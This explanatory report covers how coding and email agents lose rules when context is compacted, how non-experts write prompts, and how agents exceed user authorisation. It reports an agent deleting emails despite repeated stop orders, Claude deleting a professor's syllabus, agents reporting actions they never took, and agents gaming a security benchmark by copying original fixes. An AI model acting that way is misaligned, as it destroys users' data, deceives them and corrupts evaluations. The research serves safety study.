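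Coding agents have to follow standing rules through many steps. Ordinary coding tests run the finished program, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still pass. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models check the full record of an agent's work. Their 217 tasks have an average of 33 yes-or-no checks each, based on rules from system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and the user's requests. Eight models passed 80 to 86% of the individual checks, but passed every check in only 10 to 28% of tasks.

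Much of that gap comes from the number of rules rather than the length of the task. But full compliance also generally fell as the number of steps grew, except for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models. Longer tasks may be harder, so length may not be the only cause. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations that moved between topics, where the differences between models became clearer as they went on.

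### Summarising the history

When an agent's history approaches the limit of its context window, the software usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. If the summary omits a rule, the model can no longer see that rule unless it also appears elsewhere in the prompt.

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort emails. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. Her screenshots show her telling it to stop three times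 between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is an inference, since the screenshots show the agent's commands and her messages but, by Willison's description, no compaction summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also thought the cause might be a "be proactive" instruction she had missed when she deleted all the ones she could find beforehand. A lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which she sent after it had begun deleting emails.

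An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and almost the same instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing without approval before the software summarised the history, but it made unapproved deletions in 30 sessions afterwards. The instruction was missing from 75 of the summaries. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with two of the 25 in which the instruction survived (8%).

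Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no building on the original. The first message contained these rules, and the request for a summary asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. The average number of rules missing per summary was 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

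Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks whether the software summarised the conversation early or late. An agent can check what it has built by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the conversation, so the finished program's score doesn't show that the rules were lost. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

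Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone, which is the kind Yue gave.

Wang and colleagues' summaries did much worse, keeping only 17% of the rules on average. The team mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and inserted the rules into long conversations about other things. This artificial set-up doesn't fully explain the low figure, because no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software projects.

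The clinic's eight rules are less likely to be lost than Yue's instruction because they are in the system prompt, which software like that in Salle and colleagues' tests resends with every summary. A patient's request that the assistant never mention her appointments to her husband would be at greater risk because it would exist only in the chat.

### What helps

Laban and colleagues measured several remedies on four tasks. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores.

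| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with a warning in the system prompt that details may be missing | 60.2 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

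Restating everything at the end of the old conversation helped, but a single complete message worked much better, probably because the old conversation still contained the model's wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to list everything they have told it, and to paste the list into a new conversation. The list is worth checking first, because when the mediator did a similar job automatically, GPT-5.2 still scored 20 points lower with the rewritten requests than with the full instruction.

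Condensing the history mostly saves money. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to shorten older messages in the background, removing up to 72% of the history's tokens in ten-turn chats. Accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points on four tasks given in pieces over several messages, but the difference across all ten datasets was not statistically significant. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a plain summary raised GPT-4o mini's score by only about one point.

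Agents can also correct some of their mistakes when told about them. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of tasks in which the models passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. But a person or program has to notice the failures first, and that may happen too late to recover a deleted email.

Emphasising or repeating a rule gives it only limited protection when a conversation is summarised. In Wang and colleagues' tests, introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised one summariser's retention from 24% to 38%. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so the model sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the newest message.

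A separate list of rules worked far better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing rule into a list. The software then attached this list to each summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. With such a list, the clinic's assistant would very probably still have the patient's request about her husband after a summary dropped it.

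## What non-experts write in prompts and what they leave out

A separate list of rules can only protect rules that somebody wrote down. The clinic's receptionist never wrote one about who may ask for an attendance letter, so the model falls back on its trained defaults. Writing a prompt for a system like this is a loop:

1. State what the system should do.
2. Run it and read the output.
3. Judge whether the output is right.
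4. Revise the prompt and go back to step 2.

People without training make mistakes at every step, but the first step causes the most trouble because they often leave out something the model can't infer.

### Judging by one conversation

One of the first detailed studies of this loop was *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023). Ten people tried to build a chatbot that would guide a cook through a recipe, using a tool that let them edit the chatbot's prompt. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* profile of one of the researchers.

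The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them and struggled to make systematic progress. They avoided testing a prompt on a range of conversations and tended to treat one good or bad reply as proof that the prompt worked or didn't. They also wrote to the model as they would to a person. They were polite and rarely repeated an instruction, even after hearing that repetition could help.

The study was small and used a GPT-3-generation model. Current models follow plainly worded instructions far more often, so the advice about repetition matters less now, and politeness probably does little harm. Testing on a range of conversations is still just as important, because one good reply is weak evidence that the next will be good.

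Many people also begin with a short request. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people asking a model for help with office software. Ten started with a general question, such as how to animate in PowerPoint, as if using a search engine. Only the two who broke the task into steps got the answers they wanted. Participants considered written prompting guidelines unnecessary, and four were confident in their own prompts because the model accepted anything they typed. A language model nearly always produces something, even from a vague command that an ordinary programming language would reject with an error message.

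### Missing facts and wrong words

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied how 120 students who had taken exactly one programming course wrote and revised prompts. For each of eight small problems, students saw examples of inputs and correct outputs, then described in English what the program should do. OpenAI's Codex model wrote the code. Software did most of the judging by running the code and showing which examples it got wrong. The student could then edit the description or give up.

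The students eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of their attempts succeeded. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. About 9% of the programs that students marked as correct had failed at least one test, even though the test results were on the screen.

Many students had a mistaken idea of how the model worked. Forty-six thought it searched their text for keywords, and 13 thought it translated one line at a time. A student who thinks the model searches for keywords has good reason to swap one word for another, even when the description is missing a fact. The model's randomness also made it harder for students to learn from their mistakes. Sometimes the same description produced a different program, or an edited description produced the same wrong one.

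*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2024) used 1,749 descriptions from this experiment to test whether the students lacked technical vocabulary or left out information. One problem was to calculate a grocery bill. Six eggs at $0.99 each, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves at $3.50 each come to $14.43, or $15.4401 with 7% tax, and the expected answer was 15.44. A student correctly described the multiplication, addition and tax, but the program failed some of the tests. When the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, it passed them all.

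For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts that a good description needed, usually three to six. A student's last description succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of these facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. These figures probably overstate the effect of adding a fact. The teachers chose the facts partly by looking at successful descriptions, and students who understood a problem better may have both written fuller descriptions and avoided other mistakes.

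The students' edits are more direct evidence. Some students got stuck in a cycle, where a new description produced a wrong result they had already seen. Students solved 30% of the problems with a cycle, compared with 72% of those without one. In 90% of the cycles, the description was missing a fact, but most edits only reworded what was already there. Students broke out of a cycle 44 times, 33 times by adding a fact or more detail and only seven times with a trivial edit.

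Lucchetti and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on vocabulary. They replaced technical terms in the descriptions, one concept at a time, with other words that students had used, and had two Llama 3.1 models write 200 programs for each version. Replacing a student's own term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some substitutions made the results worse, such as "set" for a list or "print" for returning a value. But "set" and "print" mean something else in Python, so these substitutions also changed the information in the description.

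Rewording can still change individual answers, so a student who keeps rewording an incomplete description may eventually succeed by luck, even though the description is still missing information.

### Matching a request to what the system can do

Even someone who knows exactly what they want has to describe it at the right level of detail. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues call this *abstraction matching* in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). Their system let spreadsheet users type requests in which they could, for example, ask for a new column containing the year from each date. Codex turned the request into code. The system ran the code, then translated it back into plain English steps that the user could edit and run again.

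In a study with 24 people, Liu and colleagues compared a version that showed users the translated steps with one that gave general advice on writing requests. Users who saw the steps recovered better from failures, felt more in control, and better understood what the system could do and how to ask for it.

The clinic's supplier could do something similar with a set-up page that translates rule 5 as, for example, "Before deleting an appointment, show the date and time and wait for a yes. When moving an appointment, delete the old one without asking." The receptionist might never have considered that moving an appointment also involves deleting one. However, Liu and colleagues' system translated code that had already run. A language model's explanation of rule 5 is only a prediction of how the model will behave, so the receptionist would still have to test the rule.

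### Can people learn to state what they need?

Two experiments tried to teach people to specify what they want a program to do. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024), novices wrote prompts to reproduce a working chatbot or game, such as a travel adviser or Connect 4. Half then practised listing requirements with a tutor program that pointed out gaps and mistakes, while the rest watched a standard video on prompting and practised with ChatGPT. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a single lesson that fits into an ordinary class and teaches engineering students to specify a program's input, its output, how to get from input to output, and an example.

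| | Ma and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained group | 15 people, 40 minutes on requirements | 28 students, 45 minutes on prompting |
| Comparison group | 15 people, 40 minutes of video and practice | 27 students, 45 minutes on reading code |
| Measure | Requirements stated and features working | Share of eight small problems solved |
| Gain, trained group | 19.1 points | 10.8 points |
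| Gain, comparison group | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

Ma and colleagues found a large effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the score measured the exact skill practised in training, but the quality of the resulting chatbots and games also rose, by 12.7 points. The trained group still averaged only 41% at the end. They left out fewer requirements than before (3.2 per person, down from 5.6) but made slightly more mistakes in those they wrote.

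Missing requirements hurt results more than incorrect ones. The more requirements a prompt omitted, the worse the result tended to be, with a correlation of −0.49. For incorrect requirements, the correlation was close to zero, apparently because the model could often correct them. Incorrect requirements were also much rarer, which would make any effect harder to detect.

Software that rewrites prompts closed only part of the gap. After a popular prompt improver had rewritten the comparison group's final prompts, the group's gain was 7.3 points, well below 19.1. The improver could add a message for a tied game, which many games have. But in 51 opportunities, it never added the requirement to cross out the winning cells when the user hadn't mentioned it.

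Ma and colleagues then gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a more capable model. The trained group's gain grew to 23 points and the comparison group's to 2. The better model carried out stated requirements more faithfully, so stating them helped more. Both models are now old, but no improvement in capability would give a model access to a preference that the prompt's author never expressed.

Tran and colleagues' result is less certain. The lesson's estimated benefit was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, but the data are also compatible with no benefit (*p* = 0.056). Also, only the trained group had practised on the type of problem used in the test. Confidence rose much more than performance in both groups. It rose by 35.4 points in the trained group and by 21.9 points in the comparison group, which was taught nothing about prompts and barely improved on the test. A person who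 feels more capable after an hour with a model may therefore be no better at writing prompts.

### When the missing requirement is security

A student who sees 15.4401 where the answer should be 15.44 knows something is wrong, but other omissions don't show up in ordinary use. Suppose the receptionist asks a coding agent for a web page where patients can see their appointments, then logs in as a test patient and finds the right ones listed. The page would look the same even if any patient could see another's appointments by changing a number in the web address. The receptionist didn't ask for protection against this and has no reason to test for it.

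In *vibe coding*, a person describes software in ordinary language and accepts the resulting code with little or no review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured the security of such code with SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, human developers had added a feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but not how to make it secure. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the flaw had returned.

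SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most working features, completing 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About four in five of its working features therefore had a security flaw. In one task, the agent wrote a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The check accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

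These rates would probably be lower for ordinary software, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already got wrong. But the agents also had the help of a general reminder to consider security. Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to only 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself before writing code, the figure was 14.5%, and the share of working features fell to 50.0%. Stating a security requirement is therefore not always enough, at least when it names a type of flaw without specifying what the code must do.

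Attackers have already exploited some of these flaws outside the laboratory. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 article from the software company Databricks for reports of faulty login checks and secret access keys left in readable text.

### Do newer models add security unasked?

They do so more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but still in a minority of cases on the hardest tests. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% for working features and 24.0% for security. If the security score counts only features that also work, as in the original SusVibes, about 72% of the working features had security flaws. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures, according to Endor Labs.

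Endor Labs found that some agents raised their scores by looking up the original fix in a project's history instead of writing secure code themselves, and added a check to catch this. A model may also remember a published fix from its training, which wouldn't help with a new program.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) used a different set of 80 tasks. Of 11 new models, GPT-5.5 did best, producing secure code in 68% of cases, while six others scored between 50% and 53%. The average over more than 100 models and four years of testing was 56%, with no upward trend. Endor Labs and Veracode both sell security products, so they have an interest in showing that the problem persists. But Zhao and colleagues, most of them university researchers, found the same gap between working and secure code.

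The security of an application built by an agent can depend heavily on its framework, the ready-made code underneath it. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked two agents for the same web application, with logins and file uploads, without specifying the security settings. They ran 33 attacks against the results and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework. The clinic's supplier could therefore choose a framework that blocks common attacks by default, so that the receptionist doesn't have to know about them.

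### What people gain, and what a model could ask

Non-experts can now get software that they could not have written or afforded before. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests models on building web applications from scratch, with a score of 83.5%. Its applications took about 41 minutes and cost $22 each on average. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% at about $3 per application. Zhao and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of readers of The Information, a technology news site, about three-quarters of respondents said they used vibe coding, and 90% of those were satisfied. These readers are hardly typical of the public, and a satisfied user may not have noticed a security flaw. Still, for a private rota or a web page listing opening hours, the benefit may easily outweigh the risk.

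A model could reduce the risk by asking questions before it starts. Ma and colleagues' tutor did this while training learners. When a learner describing Tetris forgot to mention the title, the tutor asked what was at the top of the board. In a sample of conversations, its feedback was correct about 89% of the time. But the tutor had a complete list of the requirements, which a model building something new would lack. Ma and colleagues also note that chat tools sometimes ask narrow questions without understanding the context. *Found in Conversation* showed that training can teach models to wait for missing details, but in its tests the user always supplied them later.

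Clarifying questions seem most promising for needs that many systems share. Almost any page that displays patient records needs a rule about who may see them, so a model can generate a question about access without any information about the clinic. It is much less likely to generate one about whether Dr Osei sees new patients on Fridays. The wording matters too, because the receptionist probably couldn't answer a question about access-control policies but could easily answer "Can a mother see her son's appointments?" The answer would settle what "another person" means in rule 6.

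## When agents go beyond what their users authorised

Until the receptionist settles questions like that one, the assistant has to infer what it may do. *Authorisation* is the set of actions a user permits, either by naming them or by giving a task that plainly requires them. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has authorised it to delete temporary files, but not the only copy of a password file, even if the agent is able to delete it.

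Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a more exact definition. If *A* is the set of authorised actions, an action is *overeager* when

*action* ∉ *A*, and the action changes something or reads sensitive data

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". An agent that considers deleting a file but leaves it alone has not been overeager.

Attackers can make an agent exceed its authorisation by planting hostile instructions in a web page or an email, and the model's training in whose instructions take priority is supposed to protect the user. An overeager agent can exceed its authorisation without reading anything hostile, even when it does its task well. For example, the clinic's assistant might correctly move a patient's check-up, then cancel her hygienist appointment without being asked because the two are close together.

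### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test, AuthorizationBench, around this difference. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and the action that went too far. In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. When Zhang and colleagues ran this case, the agent reported the correct fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

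Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the circumstances. An agent can complete every task without taking the unauthorised action, but nothing in the software prevents that action. They ran each task with 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness.

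The table gives the percentage of all runs with each outcome.

| | Stayed within authorisation | Exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Did not complete the task | 6.3 | 1.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, roughly a fifth of the runs in each row exceeded the user's authorisation, so task success did not indicate whether the agent had stayed within it. Completion and unauthorised action were also uncorrelated across the 24 combinations. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 had the three highest rates of completing a task while exceeding its authorisation. A supplier who picks a model by its success rate could therefore pick one that exceeds its authorisation more often than others.

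More reasoning had no clear effect on the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For particular models and harnesses, the rate fell by as much as 5.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically reliable.

Agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when they encountered a planted malicious instruction (17.6%). The test used 87 matched pairs of tasks, with the malicious instruction in one version and the ordinary pressure in the other. The pressure was of the kind that might come from a file, a saved memory or a colleague's message. Agents may have handled the malicious instructions better because model makers train models to distrust them, whereas a note that Thursday is overbooked doesn't look like an attack. We can't infer much from these results about skilled attackers, who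 would adapt their text until it worked.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing went beyond their authorisation less often than the rest, at 14.0% against 21.6%. Differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap. The user in these tests was itself a language model, told to refuse any proposal that went beyond the instruction, and real users are less strict.

Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised. Their data don't support this for everyday use, because they built every task around an overstep that some agent had already committed and added pressure to repeat it. Nobody knows what proportion of everyday requests resemble these tasks. If it were one in 50, and agents never overstepped on the other 49, the everyday rate would be about 0.4%. The test could also miss oversteps, because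 it counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, and its tasks are short. It is better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how often one will overstep in a particular workplace, such as a clinic.

### Overeager coding agents

Qu and colleagues tested agents that write code and work with files. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files, and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the password file. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

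The scenarios came with or without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. In a first set of 76, removing that paragraph raised the overeager rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the larger set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits seems to help, but by less than the first results suggest.

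The product around the model mattered more. Across about 7,500 runs, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands still completed at least as many tasks as the others. However, Claude Code ran without its permission checks, and a user who leaves them on should see fewer overeager actions. A person who rechecked 50 runs also found that about a quarter of those the judging program had flagged were harmless, all in one type of scenario.

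In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the three harnesses, including OpenHands, had almost the same rates, from 18.1% to 19.7%. This is most likely because Zhang and colleagues gave all three the same tools and blocked nothing, while Qu and colleagues compared products that differ in when they stop and ask.

*SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents given harmless requests went beyond what users authorised at a rate of 19.5%, close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%. The agreement is a coincidence of how the tests were designed, since both looked for situations likely to bring out the behaviour and neither sampled ordinary work.

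### What people complain about

Two studies from late 2026 classify failures that happened outside the laboratory. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities about AI. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a job in a way its user hadn't expected. Mittal and colleagues sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories, some of which directly concern authorisation.

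| The agent | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Reported actions it never took | 679 | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

People complained more than three times as often about agents failing to ask a question as about agents asking an unnecessary one. This doesn't prove that agents ask too little, because people may be more likely to report a deleted file than a tedious question.

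In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI incidents into 12 types of failure. The databases draw on media reports, and an incident could belong to several types. In 261 incidents, or 38%, the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The category is broad and also includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. The system was working largely on its own in only 91 of the 261 incidents.

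Neither set of counts measures how common these failures are. People post about what annoyed or frightened them, journalists write about what is unusual, and nobody records the jobs that went well. Mittal and colleagues checked for this bias by showing 73 experienced users short descriptions of the failures and asking which ones they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking. For example, thirteen of 16 people had encountered excessive flattery, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so complaints may leave out some of the worst ones.

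### A professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026 William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message from Claude saying it had deleted the final version of his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, which left him without a year of lecture notes. According to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes.

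He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). In its apology, Claude attributed the deletion to carelessness, but that doesn't explain how checking page numbers led to deleting files, and a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause anyway.

Nobody could reasonably read Baude's request as permission to delete the syllabus. He hadn't forbidden it either, and few people would think to. A longer prompt might have helped, but his files survived because the deletion left a copy intact.

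### Rules in the prompt and permissions in software

Baude's request and Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent were both only text in a prompt, which influences a model without binding it. A *permission* enforced by software works at a later point, after the model has decided what to do:

1. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to delete a file.
2. Ordinary code between the model and the tool compares the request with a list of rules.
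3. The code carries out the request, blocks it or asks a person.

Nothing the model writes can bypass the second step, as long as the model has no other way to reach the tool. If the rule is "never delete", the file stays in place, no matter how long the conversation is or what the model has read.

Let *P* be the set of actions that the software allows. The user wants the agent to stay within *A*, the authorised actions, but the software can only guarantee that it stays within *P*. Overeager actions are therefore possible when *P* includes actions outside *A*. Baude's agent, for example, could delete files, though his task required only editing them. If *P* is too narrow, the agent can't finish the job. The two sets rarely match exactly, because *A* depends on what the user meant and *P* has to be something that code can check. An agent with permission to edit a file could still replace its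 contents with a blank page, so older versions are worth keeping even when the agent can't delete files.

Coding agents already have such controls. In Claude Code, a user can set rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools, commands and folders. These rules are hard to write if you don't know what the commands do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that instead accepts rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A language model reads each tool's description and decides which consequences the tool can have, and ordinary code then applies the user's rule.

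This brings some of the uncertainty back. In a simulation, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, because the model had misclassified them. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11%, but the software then held up 7% of harmless tools instead of 4%. Enforcement depends on accurate labels, which a programmer can write by hand when a system has only a handful of known tools, as the clinic's does.

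### Letting people write their own permissions

Yan also tested whether people can use such rules to protect themselves. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and paperwork. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each person worked in one of three ways:

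- **Approving everything:** the person allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Screening by a model:** a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** before the day began, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

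One might expect people's own rules to protect them best, but they did worst.

| | Approving everything | Screening by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on rules and approvals | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

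The gap between the first and last columns is statistically significant, but the gap between the last two is not after Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

The rules did badly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. This put the decision off until the agent was about to act, and people then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under people's own rules, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. Reading private information is the clearest example. No task that day required it, so choosing "never" would not have interfered with any of the work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

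One can fairly object to counting these approvals as failures, since a person who says yes has authorised the action, and some of the extras were welcome. All 31 people whose rules led the software to ask about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. But at least some of the approvals look more like going along with the agent than making a considered choice, because people also approved things they had earlier said they didn't want. In 56 cases, someone was asked about an action after answering "never" to an example of the same action before the day began. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

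It is unclear why the people with their own rules approved more than the others. They saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them, and the three arrangements differ in other ways besides who wrote the rules. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. The day was a simulation with no real money or messages at risk, and people might take more care with their own.

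Approvals also take time. People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. That is manageable for 18 actions, but an agent that took a thousand a day would need more than two hours of its user's attention, and people would probably stop reading the requests well before then. Writing rules first cut the number of requests by about 40% but didn't reliably save time over the one day. The saving could grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much the agent does without authorisation.

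These results also weaken the case for simply having agents ask more often. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench turned down every improper proposal, but Yan's participants accepted between 40% and 67% of such proposals. Asking works better when questions are rare and specific, and when a firm rule already handles the cases that need no thought. Yan suggests letting the software propose narrower rules based on a person's past decisions, such as always allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Yan also suggests giving people a few seconds to cancel reversible actions.

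### Cancelling an appointment

The clinic's rule 5, on confirming cancellations, is a good candidate for an enforced permission. The supplier can give the assistant a function that only proposes a cancellation, and have the calendar program delete the booking only after the patient presses a button shown beside its date, time and dentist. A patient who writes "don't ask me to confirm" may persuade the model, but the calendar program will still show the button and wait for the patient to press it.

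The permission has to cover moves and edits too, because an assistant that can edit an entry could blank it or give the slot to someone else. The program should hold the old time until the patient has accepted the new one, and stop the assistant from changing anything else in an existing entry. It should also keep cancelled bookings for a few weeks so that the receptionist can restore one, as Dropbox did for Baude.

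One button is a small burden because each patient sees it only for her own appointments. If the receptionist had to approve every cancellation, she would click yes between phone calls without reading, as Yan's participants did. Patients will sometimes do the same, and permissions can't prevent a patient with two bookings from picking the wrong one. Showing the appointment details next to the button at least gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

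Rule 5 should stay in the prompt, reworded to make clear that a cancellation isn't final until the patient presses the button. Otherwise, the assistant may tell her that everything is done while the booking is still in the calendar. Since agents sometimes report actions they never took, the message that an appointment is cancelled should come from the calendar program, not the model.

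## Unintended effects of prompt edits, and who must check for them

While rewording rule 5 for the new button, the receptionist also adds "Match the patient's tone and keep the conversation friendly" to the prompt. The line doesn't mention medicine, but it could weaken the ban on medical advice. A frightened patient with a swollen gum wants reassurance, and the friendliest reply is that it's probably nothing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed a similar line for one of the best-known chatbot failures.

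### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had asked about something else. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

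xAI didn't disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Grok told users that its prompt required it to treat the claim as real and to raise it even when the question was unrelated. If so, Grok was simply obeying, and the edit had no unintended effect on the model at all. But a chatbot's account of its own instructions is unreliable, and a narrower instruction could also have spilled over into other topics.

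xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

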